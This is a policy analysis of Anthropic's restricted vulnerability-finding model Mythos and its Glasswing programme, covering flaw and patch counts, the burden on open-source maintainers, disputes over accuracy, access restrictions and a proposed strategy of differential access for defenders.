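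Anthropic later said that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This total came from a survey that only some partners answered, and Todd notes that fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate depends on the partners that didn't answer being similar to those that did, but partners with more to report may have been more willing to answer.

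Outsiders can check more in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scanned open-source software separately and publishes the results on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
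|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of patches grew more than sixfold in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of these flaws had been reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it.

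VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard also counts patches from maintainers who never answered the report. The dashboard's higher figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone, but it is right that repairs lag far behind discoveries.

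### The work passed to maintainers

Volunteers without access to Mythos still had to deal with its results. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic now also offers an opt-in scanner for open-source projects. By October, at the projects' request, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 of the scanner's reports without checking them first.

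In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ended up with one minor flaw. VulnCheck reports that the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner, accepted six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. If each report took two hours to check, all 34 would take 68 hours, or nearly two working weeks.

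Anthropic's accuracy figure is much better, at 94.2%. But it covers only the roughly 6,400 findings that outside security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Severity is also in dispute. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

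If Anthropic checked more findings before reporting them, volunteer maintainers would have less checking to do. Cornelißen's own small project confirms each finding and sends a proof with it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has a stake in this comparison, and a method that works for 120 flaws may be too slow for 38,000. Still, unlike most volunteers, Anthropic has the money to pay more reviewers.

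### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Restricting the model did not keep everyone else out. A suspected intrusion came through one of Anthropic's suppliers. ComplexDiscovery also quotes the technology analyst Carmi Levy, who mentioned two earlier breaches involving the model and warned that more members would mean more targets. His remark is second-hand and gives no details, so it is weak evidence of how many intrusions there were and no evidence that anyone used Mythos in an attack.

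He is right that each added member raises the risk of a leak. But a stolen login is less serious than stolen weights, because Anthropic runs the model on systems it controls and can cut off the account. And a breach at a supplier is not a reason to exclude hospitals or NGOs in particular.

### Whether public models could do the same

The restriction would have protected little if public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they can't find the most sophisticated ones and are worse than its restricted model at exploiting flaws. In three weeks, customers used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

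This does not prove that a public model reproduced any particular Mythos finding. A fair test would give both models the same unpatched code with no hint of where to look, then compare their discoveries, false alarms and costs. Pointing a weaker model at a flaw Mythos has already found is a much easier test.

Other people appear to have been finding some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as evidence that others found those flaws first, although some may be Anthropic's own repeated findings.

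Mythos was the first model to complete a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack built by the UK AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Resilient Cyber notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it soon afterwards. Anthropic therefore led its closest competitor only briefly, but OpenAI also put safeguards on its model, so attackers did not necessarily catch up at the same time.

### What outsiders can check

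For undisclosed flaws, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of a finding. When Anthropic later releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match proves that Anthropic had written the finding by the time it published the hash and has not changed it since, but not that the flaw was serious. Nobody can check a finding this way while its text is still secret.

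The records also contain unexplained discrepancies. In September the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Garrity also found that separate lists of official flaw identifiers did not match. Different definitions may explain much of this, as they did in November. For the 129,000 flaws in partners' own products, outsiders have nothing to check.

Anthropic could let a few independent reviewers examine a random sample of partners' results under a confidentiality agreement. If partners supplied the records, checking 400 of the 129,000 results would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share were genuine flaws that had been patched. The reviewers would not need access to Mythos.

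### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that the debate over who gets a model has left out what defenders need to use it. In 2025 they introduced the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers, not so that selected companies gain more than others. A policy that keeps a model away from every criminal can therefore still fail if defenders gain nothing from having it.

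They accept that managed access gains time, but point out that open-weight models will keep improving and other states may build or copy similar systems. They also acknowledge that managed access hides developers' claims from scrutiny and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

Their main concern is hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and compete with banks for security staff. Suppose a rural hospital gets $100,000 in credits and a list of 300 possible flaws. Someone must work out which ones affect its equipment, test each patch and choose a time when a scanner or a patient record system can safely go offline. Without someone to do this work, the credits only help the hospital find more possible flaws.

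The plan has three parts:

1. **Triage.** Governments decide whom to help first, either by reach, such as security firms with many customers, or by the harm an attack would cost the public, such as the loss of water or power.
2. **Translation.** Developers, security firms and operators turn a general model into a tool for a particular job, and test it on a copy of a hospital or utility network before anyone uses it on the real one.
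3. **Distribution.** Engineers go to weak organisations and install the tools with their staff. A national service programme could train some of these engineers.

Translation has a precedent at ARPA-H, a US health research agency that is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with full-scale digital copies of those systems for testing. Todd's report on the October changes also supports the emphasis on staff and tools, because the security specialists he quotes agree that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty.

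Deciding whom to help first is harder. Working through large security firms would protect many customers quickly and spread the fixed cost, but it would also strengthen firms that already dominate the market. Ranking by public harm would favour power and water companies. A small NGO that holds the names of informants or refugees would be a low priority under either approach, although a breach could get people killed. Reserving a modest share of the help for such groups would fix this.

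Ee and Kraprayoon give no budget or timetable. Their plan has to work before the head start runs out, but training engineers and testing hospital software could easily take longer than Anthropic's 6 to 12 months. The plan also depends on governments that have often managed such programmes poorly. The Internet Governance Project points to a US system for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, where participation has fallen by 65% since 2020. It favours giving advanced tools directly to the people who run networks.

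That record is a good reason to doubt a central clearinghouse that mainly passes on information. It is a weaker argument against sending engineers to a hospital, because they would help with the staff shortage that made such warnings hard to use. Wide access and practical help are compatible, and weak organisations probably need both.

### What wider release showed

Anthropic widened access in stages, withholding most of the models' offensive capabilities at each stage. Fable 5, the public version released in June, blocked most security work. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, but they received only a list of flaws and suggested patches and could not instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says this arrangement carries much less risk than direct access. The same post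 announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

This scanner is a less restrictive safeguard than excluding organisations from the model. A hospital's supplier can benefit from the model without passing the checks for a red team, and a criminal who steals the supplier's login cannot ask for an attack program. The scanner could still reveal flaws in stolen code. Anthropic introduced it more than four months after Glasswing launched, and an earlier start would have helped many organisations that were waiting for access.

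Google counted 141 exploited flaws in 2026 by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It attributed the rise to the rapid use of serious flaws, many of them already public, and nothing in its figures connects the rise to Mythos. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The number may be low because patching succeeded or because the flaws were never useful to attackers.

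Anthropic did not release Mythos to everyone in 2026, even in the October expansion, so no one can compare the delay's results with those of a general release. There is good evidence that the delay gave some large software makers useful time, since Mozilla had fixed its flaws by May. Open-source projects benefited much less, with about one in eight reported flaws patched after seven months. Hospitals and utilities outside the selected group benefited somewhat from their suppliers' patches, but most could not apply for the model themselves until October, when half of the longest head start Anthropic had estimated was gone.
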